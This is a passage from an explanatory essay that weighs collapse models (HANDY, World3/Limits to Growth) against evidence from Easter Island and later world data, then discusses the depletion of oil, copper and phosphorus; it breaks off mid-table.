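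The last case collapsed even though it met the condition, which is necessary but not sufficient. A lasting population was possible, but the society overshot it too far to settle there. Badoual and colleagues then tried to rescue the society late in its decline. Cutting h from 2.5 to 1.4 let nature recover, but the population still died out eventually, because 1.4 is less than the 1.67 that each person consumed. Cutting consumption to 1 as well led to a lasting population. The same measures taken slightly later would have failed.

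Later in that simulation, the old rates of harvest and consumption were restored, and the society survived. The rates that had nearly destroyed it were now safe because the population was small and the stock that had fed its rapid growth was gone. The stock had helped cause the decline as well as postpone it, by letting the population grow too large to sustain itself at those rates.

The model represents damage to nature by lowering C as population rises. With h = 1.9 and B* = 1, a population can last only if C stays above 0.9. When nature recovered as population fell, the society reached a steady state, even if both damage and recovery were delayed. The population died out when C stayed permanently at its lowest value.

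The abstract's claim that permanent damage "inevitably" causes collapse is stronger than the results support. The conclusion's wording, that collapse is "often unavoidable", fits them better. With h = 1 and B* = 0.6, a society can survive as long as C stays above 0.4, and permanent damage caused extinction only when each person did at least three times as much harm as in the previous example. The outcome depends on how far C is above the survival threshold before the damage occurs.

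Badoual and colleagues say that realistic predictions are beyond the scope of their work. Their equations assume that nothing can replace the stock, that no invention raises C, and that people multiply whenever they are well supplied. The simulations show that collapse can follow from these assumptions, but not how likely it is in any real society.

### What happened on Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, seems an obvious real case to compare with these models. It covers only 164 square kilometers and lies more than 1,900 kilometers from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesian settlers arrived in the twelfth or thirteenth century, and most of the palm forest was gone by the time Europeans arrived in 1722. According to a story that Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* made famous, the population grew to about 15,000, destroyed the forest and then fell by at least 80% in the 1600s through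 famine and war.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) tested this story with DNA. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations because they descend from a few survivors. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed collapse. They inferred that the population was smallest around the time of settlement, about 800 years before these islanders were born, and had grown steadily since. They also simulated many possible histories and compared the resulting genomes with the real ones. Histories in which a collapse left half the population or less did not fit, but a smaller decline is harder to rule out.

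The island's population did collapse later, for a different reason. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and after a smallpox outbreak, only about 110 people remained.

The archaeological evidence points the same way but is weaker. Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) inferred several population declines from 244 such dates and linked them to a changing climate that reduced the island's food supply. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) replied that the apparent peak around 1500 probably came from how Lima's team converted radiocarbon ages into calendar years.

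DiNapoli and colleagues allowed for this in their own analysis of 201 dates, and in all four of their models the population grew steadily until Europeans arrived. They had too few dates to tell whether deforestation or drought had slowed that growth. Lima and colleagues do infer declines, but they attribute them in large part to climate, not simply to the islanders overusing their resources.

A third line of evidence is how much food the island could produce. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to estimate that these gardens covered only 0.76 square kilometers, about a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate. They calculated that the gardens could have fed at most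 about 3,900 people, too few for the population to have crashed from 15,000.

That calculation appears to contain an error. 0.76 square kilometers is 76 hectares, but the population estimates use 760. With the correct conversion, the same method gives a maximum of about 390 people, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 who lived there when Europeans arrived. Either the survey missed many gardens or most food came from elsewhere, so the population can't be estimated from the measured garden area. The archaeologist Christopher Stevenson, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All*, also thinks the study greatly underestimates the area of gardens. The main evidence against a collapse in the 1600s therefore comes from the genomes.

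The islanders did clear the forest, and the rats that came with them probably helped stop it growing back. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues stress that their results concern population and cannot measure ecological damage. But DiNapoli and colleagues report that gardens quickly replaced the trees and that there is no evidence palms were an important food. If so, clearing the forest may have increased the food supply.

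This undermines Brander and Taylor's model as an account of Easter Island. The fall in population it was built to explain probably did not happen, so reproducing that fall is no evidence for the model. The model also assumes that people live on a single resource they cannot replace, whereas the islanders lost a forest and built gardens. Mathematically, harvesting a slow-growing resource can still lead to overshoot, and the same model can produce a steady population with other parameter values. The results of HANDY and its extension do not depend on Easter Island, but they have lost what seemed the clearest historical example of the collapse they describe.

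## How well has the Limits to Growth model matched the world since 1972?

Unlike the smaller models of overshoot, World3 simulates the whole world economy and produces dated results, which people can compare with what has happened since. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first results in *The Limits to Growth*. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal international group concerned with social and environmental problems.

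### How World3 works

The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100 and has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It has about 150 equations, according to an American Scientist article whose writer translated the program line by line. Twelve of them track levels, such as the number of people, and 21 set flows, such as births or investment. The rest carry information between the sectors, and more than 400 constants and table entries set the strength of these connections. The model treats the whole world as a single region, coal, iron and diamonds as one resource, and pesticides and nuclear waste as one pollutant.

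Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More capital (factories and machines) produces more output, and part of that output becomes new capital. These loops can stop because farmland is limited, the resource stock shrinks, or pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Pollution causes harm only decades after its release, so growth can continue well after the damage has become unavoidable.

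The most important link in the model's best-known run is between resources and capital. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, explains that extracting resources takes 5% of all capital until about half of the original stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 50% while 30% of the stock is still in the ground. This reduces the capital left for everything else from 95% of the total to 50%. Industry can no longer replace its worn-out machines, farms receive less fertilizer and equipment, and health services shrink, so the death rate rises.

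Slower population growth alone does not prevent collapse in the model. In one run in *The Limits to Growth*, births equal deaths from 1975 onward, but capital keeps growing exponentially until the industrial system collapses from resource depletion.

### The four main scenarios

The 1972 book contained twelve scenarios, and updates in 1992 and 2004 added more. Researchers who compare the model with data mostly use four of them.

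| Scenario | Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical patterns continue | Resource depletion, followed by collapse |
| Business as usual 2 (BAU2) | As BAU, with twice the resources | Pollution, followed by collapse |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | As BAU2, with exceptionally fast technical progress | Rising cost of technology, followed by a moderate decline |
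| Stabilized world (SW) | As CT, with smaller families and a cap on industrial output | Deliberate choice; population and welfare level off |

In the 1972 version of BAU, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015. The death rate rises from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population shrinks by half a billion per decade. Average living standards end up close to those of the early twentieth century.

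The comprehensive technology (CT) scenario assumes much more technological progress than past experience justifies. In the 2004 version, technology improves by 4% a year, and pollution emissions are meant to be 48% below their 2000 level by 2040. The stabilized world (SW) scenario adds the assumptions that birth control is perfect and that society puts health and education ahead of industrial growth.

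The economist William Nordhaus objected that the stabilized world (SW) scenario would leave people poor. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) quotes the 1992 update's target of $350 of industrial output per person, which the update compared to South Korea's level. South Korea's actual GDP per person was about $7,200. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted that to a national income of about $1,900 per person in 1990, still less than half the world average at the time.

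### The first critics

The 1972 book did not predict that resources would run out by 1990 or that the economy would collapse by 2000, though many people believe it did and some critics dismissed it for those supposed predictions. The more serious early objections concerned the model's assumptions.

In 1973 Nordhaus criticized World2, a smaller model by the engineer Jay Forrester from which World3 developed, in a paper called *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He complained that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship or variable from real data, and plotted one of the model's assumptions about birth rates against data from actual countries to show that it did not match.

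The chemist Ugo Bardi defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had examined one of the model's equations in isolation, holding every other influence on births constant, whereas in the real countries those influences changed as incomes rose. When Forrester ran the complete model in 1974, its birth rates fell with income roughly as the real ones did. This answers the example about births but doesn't show that the hundreds of other numbers in World3 are right. Bardi accepts that its builders chose those numbers to be broadly consistent with history rather than fitting them rigorously.

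Nordhaus's other objection was that the models left out continuing technological progress and did not let abundant inputs replace scarce ones. His 1992 paper shows how much this matters. In a simplified economy with fixed land and a shrinking supply of resources, output per person grows at the rate

g = [h − (1 − a − b)n − cμ] / (1 − b)

Here h is the rate of technological progress, n is population growth and μ is the rate at which resource use falls each year. The shares of labor, capital and resources in output are a, b and c, which Nordhaus set at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. He set n at 1% and μ at 0.5%. Without technological progress, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year. Progress of 0.25% a year is enough to stop the fall. With progress of 1%, the low end of the historical range for rich countries, output per person grows by about 0.9% a year.

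This result depends on how easily capital and labor can replace resources, and Nordhaus did not claim to have proved that growth will continue. He wrote that if an essential resource has no substitute, even perfect markets cannot prevent decline, because prices can only reflect the scarcity, not remove it.

A group at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. They too argued that the model underestimated people's ability to invent solutions. They examined its data sector by sector and found some of it too thin for how the modelers used it. They also objected that the model could not run backward in time and reproduce the past. Turner answers that a model can run forward properly even if it cannot run backward, which is true of many models in which different pasts lead to similar presents.

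Defenders also point out that CT assumes faster technological progress than the world has ever sustained, and output still declines. But progress costs nothing and compounds forever in Nordhaus's economy, while in World3's CT scenario it uses up more and more capital until its cost becomes the new limit. The disagreement is therefore about how much it costs to keep solving problems of scarcity and pollution, and neither model can settle that question.

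### Which scenario did the world follow?

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best. Turner reached the same conclusion in 2014, with most of the data extended to 2010, and suggested that the 2008 global financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse projected in that scenario.

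Turner's comparison was least conclusive for nonrenewable resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the business-as-usual (BAU) scenario. He used two estimates of the world's original stock of fossil fuels, one two and a half times as large as the other. The share remaining matched BAU under the low estimate and the comprehensive technology (CT) scenario under the high one. His industrial output data ended in 2007, before BAU's downturn was due.

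Turner also checked the model's assumption about extraction. Studies of oil have found an energy return of 10 to 20 units for each unit spent on getting it, so extraction takes 5% to 10% of the energy produced. Turner treats this as support for the mechanism behind the collapse, but 5% is the share that World3 assumes while resources are still easy to get. When extraction takes half of all capital, the equivalent energy return would be only 2, far below the range found for oil.

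Later data moved away from the standard run (BAU). Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros extended the comparison to about 2016 in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (2019). World population was about 11% above the standard run. Far more of the resource stock remained than in the model, and output per person, measured by GDP, was beginning to rise above the model's curve. They pointed out that an ordinary exponential curve would have matched population and output as well as the model did.

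Herrington's 2021 paper *Update to limits to growth* compared ten variables with the 2004 versions of all four scenarios. A scenario could count as the closest fit for a variable only if it came within 20% of the latest value and within 50% of the latest five-year change, and its average error over the whole period was below 20%. Tied scenarios each counted as a closest fit. CT was a closest fit seven times, BAU2 six times, BAU four times and SW three times. For two variables, no scenario qualified.

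The article grew out of *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a thesis written under an earlier surname. Branderhorst had expected BAU to fit best again, and warned that a few more years of data could reverse the result. For example, only CT qualified on human welfare, because its rate of change was within the permitted range at 40% too low, while BAU2's was just outside it at 62% too low.

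The five-year changes are more informative than the tally because they show what happened as the scenarios began to change direction. By the end of the comparison, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in BAU, but the actual figure was still rising. Welfare was already falling in BAU but still rising in reality. Food per person was moving in the opposite direction from the actual figures in all four scenarios, which is why none of them qualified on food. The model therefore did well on levels, which mostly reflect decades of steady growth, but much worse on the downturns that make it distinctive.

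### Why the scenarios look alike

BAU and BAU2 differ mainly in the size of the resource stock, which has almost no effect on anything else in World3 until half the stock is gone. Until then, extraction takes 5% of capital in both scenarios, so population, food and industry follow practically the same path. Similarly, Sandberg and colleagues built their S-curves to be exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. In the 2004 version, the scenarios hardly separate before 2020, so the closest fit up to that date is weak evidence of which path the world will take.

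Only the resource data could have distinguished BAU from BAU2 earlier, because the same rate of use depletes a stock twice as large half as fast in percentage terms. When half the resources are gone in BAU, about three quarters should remain in BAU2. But Herrington gave both scenarios the same curve because both start at 100%. This seems to be a mistake, and it removed the only variable that differs between the scenarios from the start.

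The choice of measure can also reverse the result. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) compared the same 2004 versions of BAU and BAU2 with about fifty years of data and found BAU slightly closer. For industrial output, it compared yearly growth rates, and on that measure BAU2's error was nearly twice BAU's. BAU2 did better on Herrington's measure, which covered the latest five years.

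### Refitting the model

Nebel and colleagues then adjusted the model itself. They selected 35 of its parameters and eight data series: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resources, services, human welfare and ecological footprint, which measures the demands people make on nature. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air stands in for all pollution, fossil fuel use for all nonrenewable resources, and an education index for all services.

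The error for each series was the typical gap between model and data as a share of the data's average. The total error combined all eight series, with the most weight on population. A program changed one parameter at a time, tried 60 values for it, and kept whichever change reduced the total error most. It repeated this until further changes made little difference.

The combined error fell from 0.3318 in BAU to 0.2719, an improvement of 18%. The results for each series were mixed.

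| Data series | BAU | BAU2 | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The fit improved a good deal for industrial output, pollution and services. It was slightly worse than in BAU for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. An error above 1 for food means the model's yearly growth rate was typically off by more than the average growth rate.

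Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than a century, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The program could widen its search whenever a better value lay outside the range, and evidently nothing prevented it from choosing impossible values. A better fit that depends on such values is weak evidence that the model describes the economy correctly.

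The initial stock of resources came out 30% larger than in BAU. This number has the largest effect on the date of the collapse, but its estimate depended on where the search began. When Nebel and colleagues started with BAU's stock, the estimate ended slightly below it. When they started with twice as much, the estimate ended between BAU and BAU2, with a slightly lower total error. Several different stock sizes therefore fit the fifty years of data about equally well, as one would expect if the size of the stock hardly affects the economy until half of it is gone.

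In the refitted run, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, followed by food and then population. Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030 and attribute it to resource depletion. But they also write that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that the model's connections are valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves. World3 keeps its social and economic relationships constant, while real societies would rearrange theirs in a crisis. If the model is valid only while the curves are rising, it can at most indicate that growth is about to end, not whether a collapse, a slow decline or a plateau would come next.

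### Testing the date

Nebel and colleagues saw signs that the turn from growth to decline had begun. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, had started to fall, and in 2020 the world's death rate rose for the first time since 1964. Both changes coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and both have since reversed. By 2023 the index was above its pre-pandemic level. World population passed 8 billion in 2022 and is still growing by about 70 million a year. World industrial production grew in both 2024 and 2025, and in October the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026.

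A collapse is still possible within the period that Nebel and colleagues named, which runs until 2030, but their refitted run has already been wrong about industrial output. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, entered their parameters into the same program and found that industrial output in the model collapses by 2025 at the latest. Warm supports the model and thinks the world is close to its limits, but writes that the slump "did not occur".

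He argues that the pandemic had distorted the data, so the refitting produced too small a stock of resources. He changed only that number, choosing the value that best matched the world's production of motor vehicles. The result was 1.55 trillion tons, compared with 1.3 trillion in the 2023 study. With that stock, industrial output in the model peaks at about the present.

Vehicle production is a narrow basis for this estimate. It reached a high in 2017 and had only returned to about that level by 2025, while total industrial output kept growing. Warm compared three values for the resource stock and found that vehicle production could fit any of them, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028.

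He also looked for independent support by extrapolating past fossil fuel production to estimate how much people will ever extract. This gave 2.05 trillion tons for the whole world, which he reduced to 1.8 trillion as the most likely figure. Only his estimate for the world without China came to 1.55 trillion, which is weak support for a number he had obtained from a model of the whole world and from vehicle figures that include China, the largest producer. He also doubts whether the model's resource units correspond to tons of fossil fuel at all.

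### Can the model still fail a test?

Revising an estimate when new data arrive is normal scientific practice, and nobody in 1972 knew how much oil, coal or ore the Earth held. But Warm inferred the resource stock from the output that the model is supposed to predict. If industry keeps growing, this method will give a larger stock and a later peak. A missed date can therefore never count against the theory, because a large enough stock fits any record of growth.

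The expected peak in industrial output has kept moving later. According to Nordhaus, the 1992 update had industrial output per person peaking in about 2010. The refitted model put the peak in total industrial output at about 2023, and Warm now puts it at about 2025. The 1992 update also had food per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the following three decades, but food per person has risen since 1994. Herrington writes that every turning point in the books' graphs lies after 2000, but Nordhaus had obtained the program from its authors and read the 1994 date from its results.

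A fair test would fix the resource stock in advance from geological evidence and hold the model to the peak date it then gives. An error in the stock would not postpone the result indefinitely, because doubling the resources delays the peak by only about 15 to 17 years in the runs that Warm lists. In her 2021 article, Herrington expected growth to halt within about a decade in BAU2 and CT, the two scenarios that fitted best. If industrial output and food per person are still rising steadily at the end of the 2030s, those scenarios will have failed too.

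Defenders often reply that the model's main purpose was never to predict dates. The Limits to Growth presented World3 as a way to study patterns of behavior, and Nebel and colleagues agree that the dynamics of the system matter more than the value of any parameter at a given time. The strength of this defense depends on how stable the pattern is.

In 1976 Pieter Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh reported that changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the collapse of world population in the model. Heath and colleagues reproduce one set of changes from that study, in which capital produces less, wears out sooner, and leaves less output for reinvestment. Turner repeated the experiment and found that the changes only postponed the collapse. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades before it fell, so the changes had in effect moved the model toward the stabilized world (SW)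 scenario by slowing the growth of capital. Even so, a modest error in three parameters can turn an imminent collapse in the model into decades of stagnation.

Heath and colleagues tested the pattern more thoroughly by running the model a million times with randomly varied parameters. They typically varied each parameter by 5% to 20%, depending on how much evidence supported it. The results varied widely. The standard deviation for population, for example, reached about 1.5 billion people, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the model's standard run. Yet more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape of growth, peak and decline.

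In another run, Turner kept extraction costs low for longer to represent new methods such as hydraulic fracturing. The collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper, because the economy had grown larger and used more of the resource stock before costs rose.

These results rebut the charge that the collapse comes from a few badly chosen numbers. But all the runs use the same equations, so they cannot show that the equations are right. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". An economy in the model can't replace coal with sunlight, however cheap solar panels become. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues more broadly that the design of the scenarios makes every growth-based path, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse.

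Adding renewable energy would not necessarily keep growth going. Heath and colleagues cite a 2012 energy model by Michael Dale and others in which renewable supply grows strongly, but total energy production still falls sharply after 2060. With renewables in the model, the outcome depends on how quickly they can expand and what they cost to build, and refitting World3 to past data cannot determine either.

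## Is the world running out of essential resources or room for its waste?

The date of collapse in World3 depends mainly on the size of the resource stock, which can't be inferred from past output. Geological surveys publish figures for individual minerals every year, but these are usually for reserves, which are far smaller than the total amount in the Earth and can grow even as people use the minerals.

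### Reserves, resources and depletion times

Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies can extract profitably at current prices with current technology. Resources also include known deposits that cost too much to mine today and deposits that geologists expect to find. The total stock in the Earth's crust is much larger, but most of it is scattered thinly through ordinary rock. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) calls the total stock a hard limit because physics sets it. It calls reserves a soft limit because they depend on practical difficulties such as access.

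In *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Flanagan (2026) estimates world copper reserves at 980 million tons. Resources total about 5 billion tons, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits. The top kilometer of the continents holds roughly 10 trillion tons, based on an average concentration of about 0.003% in the upper crust.

Mining companies have little reason to pay for proof of ore that they won't dig for fifty years, so reserves are a working stock that they replenish as they mine. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tons of copper reserves, enough for about 45 years at the rate of mining then. Mines have since produced more than 700 million tons, and present reserves would last 43 years at today's rate, which is almost four times as high. Reserves grew because exploration found more ore and better methods made poorer ore worth mining.

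A resource runs out sooner if its use keeps growing. By Bartlett's depletion formula, a stock that would last 100 years at constant use lasts about 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. A stock five times as large would last about 92 years at the same growth rate.

*The Limits to Growth* printed a table of such figures in 1972. It gave copper 36 years at constant use, 21 years if use kept growing at 4.6% a year, and 48 years at that same growth rate if the stock was five times the known reserves. All three periods have passed. The fivefold guess was close, since the copper mined after 1970 and today's reserves add up to about 1.7 billion tons. The 48-year figure was too low mainly because copper use grew only about half as fast as the table assumed.

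Reserve growth shows that companies have been good at turning resources into reserves, but it can't continue forever. The date that matters most to an economy is the terminal point, when suppliers can no longer deliver a resource at the rate the economy needs. This can come long before the resource is used up if what is left is slow or costly to extract. It may never come if people stop needing the resource first.

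### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert tried to forecast the rate of supply directly. In 1956 he argued that oil production in any region starts at zero, must eventually return to zero, and has to add up to the total amount that people can extract. He later gave the curve an equation by assuming that cumulative production, Q, follows a logistic path toward that total, U. Yearly production is then

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

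In a logistic model of oil production, output peaks when half the recoverable oil has been extracted. Because early growth is nearly exponential, multiplying the recoverable total by F delays the peak by only about (ln F)/r years, where r is the early annual growth rate. Hubbert used two totals for the United States without Alaska, 150 and 200 billion barrels, which put the peak in about 1965 and 1970 respectively, so a third more oil delayed it by only about five years.

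US oil production peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had predicted, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to about 5 million by 2008. Shale oil then raised it to more than 13 million. The United States has now produced more than 200 billion barrels, so his estimate of the total that could be produced was too low. His forecast held for a while because American companies had already found most of the large conventional fields by 1956, and no method then in use could extract oil from shale at a profit.

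Forecasts of world oil production were less accurate. In his 1956 paper, Hubbert predicted that it would peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but production that year was more than twice as high and still rising. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected a peak within about ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's, predicted that it would come on Thanksgiving Day 2005.

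These forecasts would have been about right if they had predicted an end to growth only in easily extracted oil. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments of oil-importing countries, reported that conventional crude oil had probably peaked in 2006. Prices had risen steeply by 2008, as a forecaster of scarcity would expect. But the high prices also paid for shale wells and Canadian oil sands, so total production kept growing.

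### Peaks caused by scarcity and by falling demand

Oil production can also peak because buyers want less oil. Prices should rise as output falls if scarcity causes the peak, but if falling demand causes it, prices should fall and companies should leave oil in the ground. A Hubbert curve could fit the production figures equally well in both cases.

The IEA's latest outlook, published in November 2026, projects oil demand of just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035 if governments carry out their stated policies, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In a new scenario where importing countries respond to this year's disruption from the Iran war by electrifying faster, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day by 2035.

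Other forecasts show no peak in oil demand. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) describes an IEA scenario in which governments add no new policies and demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050. OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, expected 123 million at the time, and it raised its long-term forecast again in June, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). OPEC's members gain if investors believe demand will last, so its figure deserves some caution.

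The IEA's scenarios assume different government policies but nearly the same amount of oil. The world has about 1.7 trillion barrels of proved reserves and uses about 37 billion a year. Between now and 2050, it would burn roughly 820 billion barrels in the fast-electrification scenario and 940 billion in the scenario with no new policies. Even without new discoveries, more than 40% of present reserves would remain in both scenarios.

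However, reserve figures for oil are less reliable than those for most metals. In the 1980s, several OPEC members raised theirs by a total of about 300 billion barrels without reporting matching discoveries, when reserves could affect a country's production quota. Much of the later increase came from Canadian oil sands and Venezuelan extra-heavy oil, which take more energy to extract and refine than much of the oil they replaced.

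A third cause of this year's fall in oil use is war, which has curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the Gulf has lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply, about four weeks of world consumption. Such a shortage can do great economic harm while the oil fields remain as full as before, so it is evidence about politics and shipping routes more than depletion. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, notes that the International Energy Agency's main scenarios barely changed from last year despite the crisis.

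### Energy return

Oil has one limit that no price can remove. Energy return on energy invested (EROI) is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. The share left over for everything else is

1 − 1/EROI

If an energy source returns 50 units of energy for each unit used to extract it, 98% of the energy is left for other uses. At a return of 10, 90% is left, and at 2, only half. A fall from 50 to 10 therefore makes little difference, but a fall from 10 to 2 would be disastrous for an economy with no other energy source. Below 1, extraction uses more energy than it delivers. A higher oil price doesn't help, because the energy needed for drilling also becomes more expensive. Companies might still extract oil for plastics or jet fuel, using power from another source.

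Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, tried to date this limit for the whole world. They fitted equations of the same form as Bardi and Lavacchi's to oil data for 1965 to 2012. In their projection, production peaks in about 2041 and the return drops below 1 by 2081. Capital peaks at the same time in the projection, which they treat as a sign of unsustainable investment.

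Their equations explain that coincidence. If L₁ is the remaining oil, L₂ is capital, and η, k₂ and k₃ are constants, the model has

EROI = (ηk₂/k₃)L₁

dL₂/dt = k₃L₂(EROI − 1)

Capital grows when the return is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so capital must peak when the return falls to 1, whatever the data. In the first equation, the return is also proportional to the remaining oil, so the model excludes any gain from better drilling. The data end before most of the shale boom.

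This "extended" return counts the energy used for vehicles and roads as energy spent obtaining oil. Nakaya and Matsushima assume that vehicles and roads take 64% of the energy produced, a share that an earlier study estimated for the United States. People build roads because they want to travel, so an extended return below 1 does not mean that oil wells use more energy than they produce. The 2081 date is therefore weak evidence for a terminal point.

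Comparisons with other energy sources also depend on the stage at which energy is measured. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels provide about 6 units of energy for each unit used to supply them when measured as finished fuels delivered to users, and about 3 when measured as electricity. Both figures are far below the usual estimates at the mine or well. Wind and solar power produce electricity directly, so the fair comparison is with the lower figure, and they compare well with it.

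### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. He thought that a shortage raises prices, and that high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes that leave them better off than before. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, accepted with his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September they made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more ten years later, after correction for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

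World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07, so the metals had lost more than half their real value.

Simon was partly lucky. Prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, and tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement to support its price collapsed. Simon would have won again from 1990 to 2000, but Ehrlich would have won easily from 2000 to 2010, when China's industrialization drove metal prices up. In 2010, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet over ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

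Ten years is too short to separate the effect of depletion on prices from the effects of booms and recessions. Copper cost about 99 cents a pound in London in 1980, or $3.87 in 2025 money. Flanagan reports an average of $4.40 for 2025. The real price rose by about 14% over 45 years, while miners dug up more than twice the reserves known in 1970. That is a very small rise for a metal that is supposed to be running out, although Simon would have expected copper to become steadily cheaper over so long a period.

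### Copper

As miners use up the best ore, they have to move more rock for each kilogram of metal. For ore containing 1% copper, Halloy and colleagues put the amount at 100 kilograms of rock per kilogram of copper. Typical ore now contains about 0.6%, which means about 170 kilograms of rock, and the energy for digging and crushing rises in proportion. American mines worked ore with around 2% copper in the early twentieth century. Giant trucks and better ways of separating minerals made poor ore profitable, so falling grades alone don't mean scarcity. But lower grades reduced output at several US mines in 2025, according to Flanagan.

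Ordinary rock, by contrast, is about 0.003% copper, so producing a kilogram would take more than 30 tons of rock. Each ton would also need much more energy to process, because the copper atoms are bound inside common silicate minerals instead of forming separate grains that a mill can sort out. The geologist Brian Skinner called this jump in energy the mineralogical barrier in 1976. It puts most of the 10 trillion tons of copper out of practical reach unless energy becomes extremely cheap.

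Using copper doesn't destroy it, so recycling can in principle stretch the supply a long way. Scrap provides about 30% of US supply, but most of it is factory trimmings that never reached a user. Discarded products provided 160,000 tons in 2025, only about 7% of US consumption excluding factory trimmings. One reason is that much of the copper mined so far is still in use in buildings and power lines. If people recovered 90% of copper after each use, every ton mined would provide ten tons of use in total. If demand grew 3% a year, it would absorb that tenfold gain in 77 years.

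Other materials can replace copper in most of its uses. Aluminum can replace it in power cables and car radiators, plastic in water pipes, and optical fiber in telecommunications. Aluminum cables have to be thicker, but aluminum is more than a thousand times as abundant in the Earth's crust. Temporary copper shortages are a more likely problem than depletion. A new mine usually takes more than a decade to open, so demand from electrification could exceed supply for years at a time, even with plenty of ore in the ground.

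### Phosphorus

Phosphorus is the hardest case for the argument that substitutes can replace scarce resources. Every living cell needs it for DNA, membranes and the molecule that carries energy within the cell, and no other element can replace it. Farmers replenish what their crops remove with fertilizer made from phosphate rock. The US Geological Survey's summary *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026) states that agriculture has no substitute for phosphorus, but it also reports "no imminent shortages".

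Mines produced 250 million tons of phosphate rock in 2025. Reserves of 73 billion tons would last 292 years at that rate, and resources exceed 300 billion tons. The table compares oil, copper and phosphate rock. Its last column uses wider resources of 6 trillion barrels of technically recoverable oil, 5 billion tons of copper and 300 billion tons of phosphate rock.

| Material | Reserves | Yearly use | Reserves at constant use | Reserves at 2% growth | Resources at 2% growth |
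|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1.7 trillion barrels | 37 billion barrels | 46 years | 33 years | 72 years |
| Copper | 980 million tons | 23 million tons | 43 years | 31 years | 84 years |
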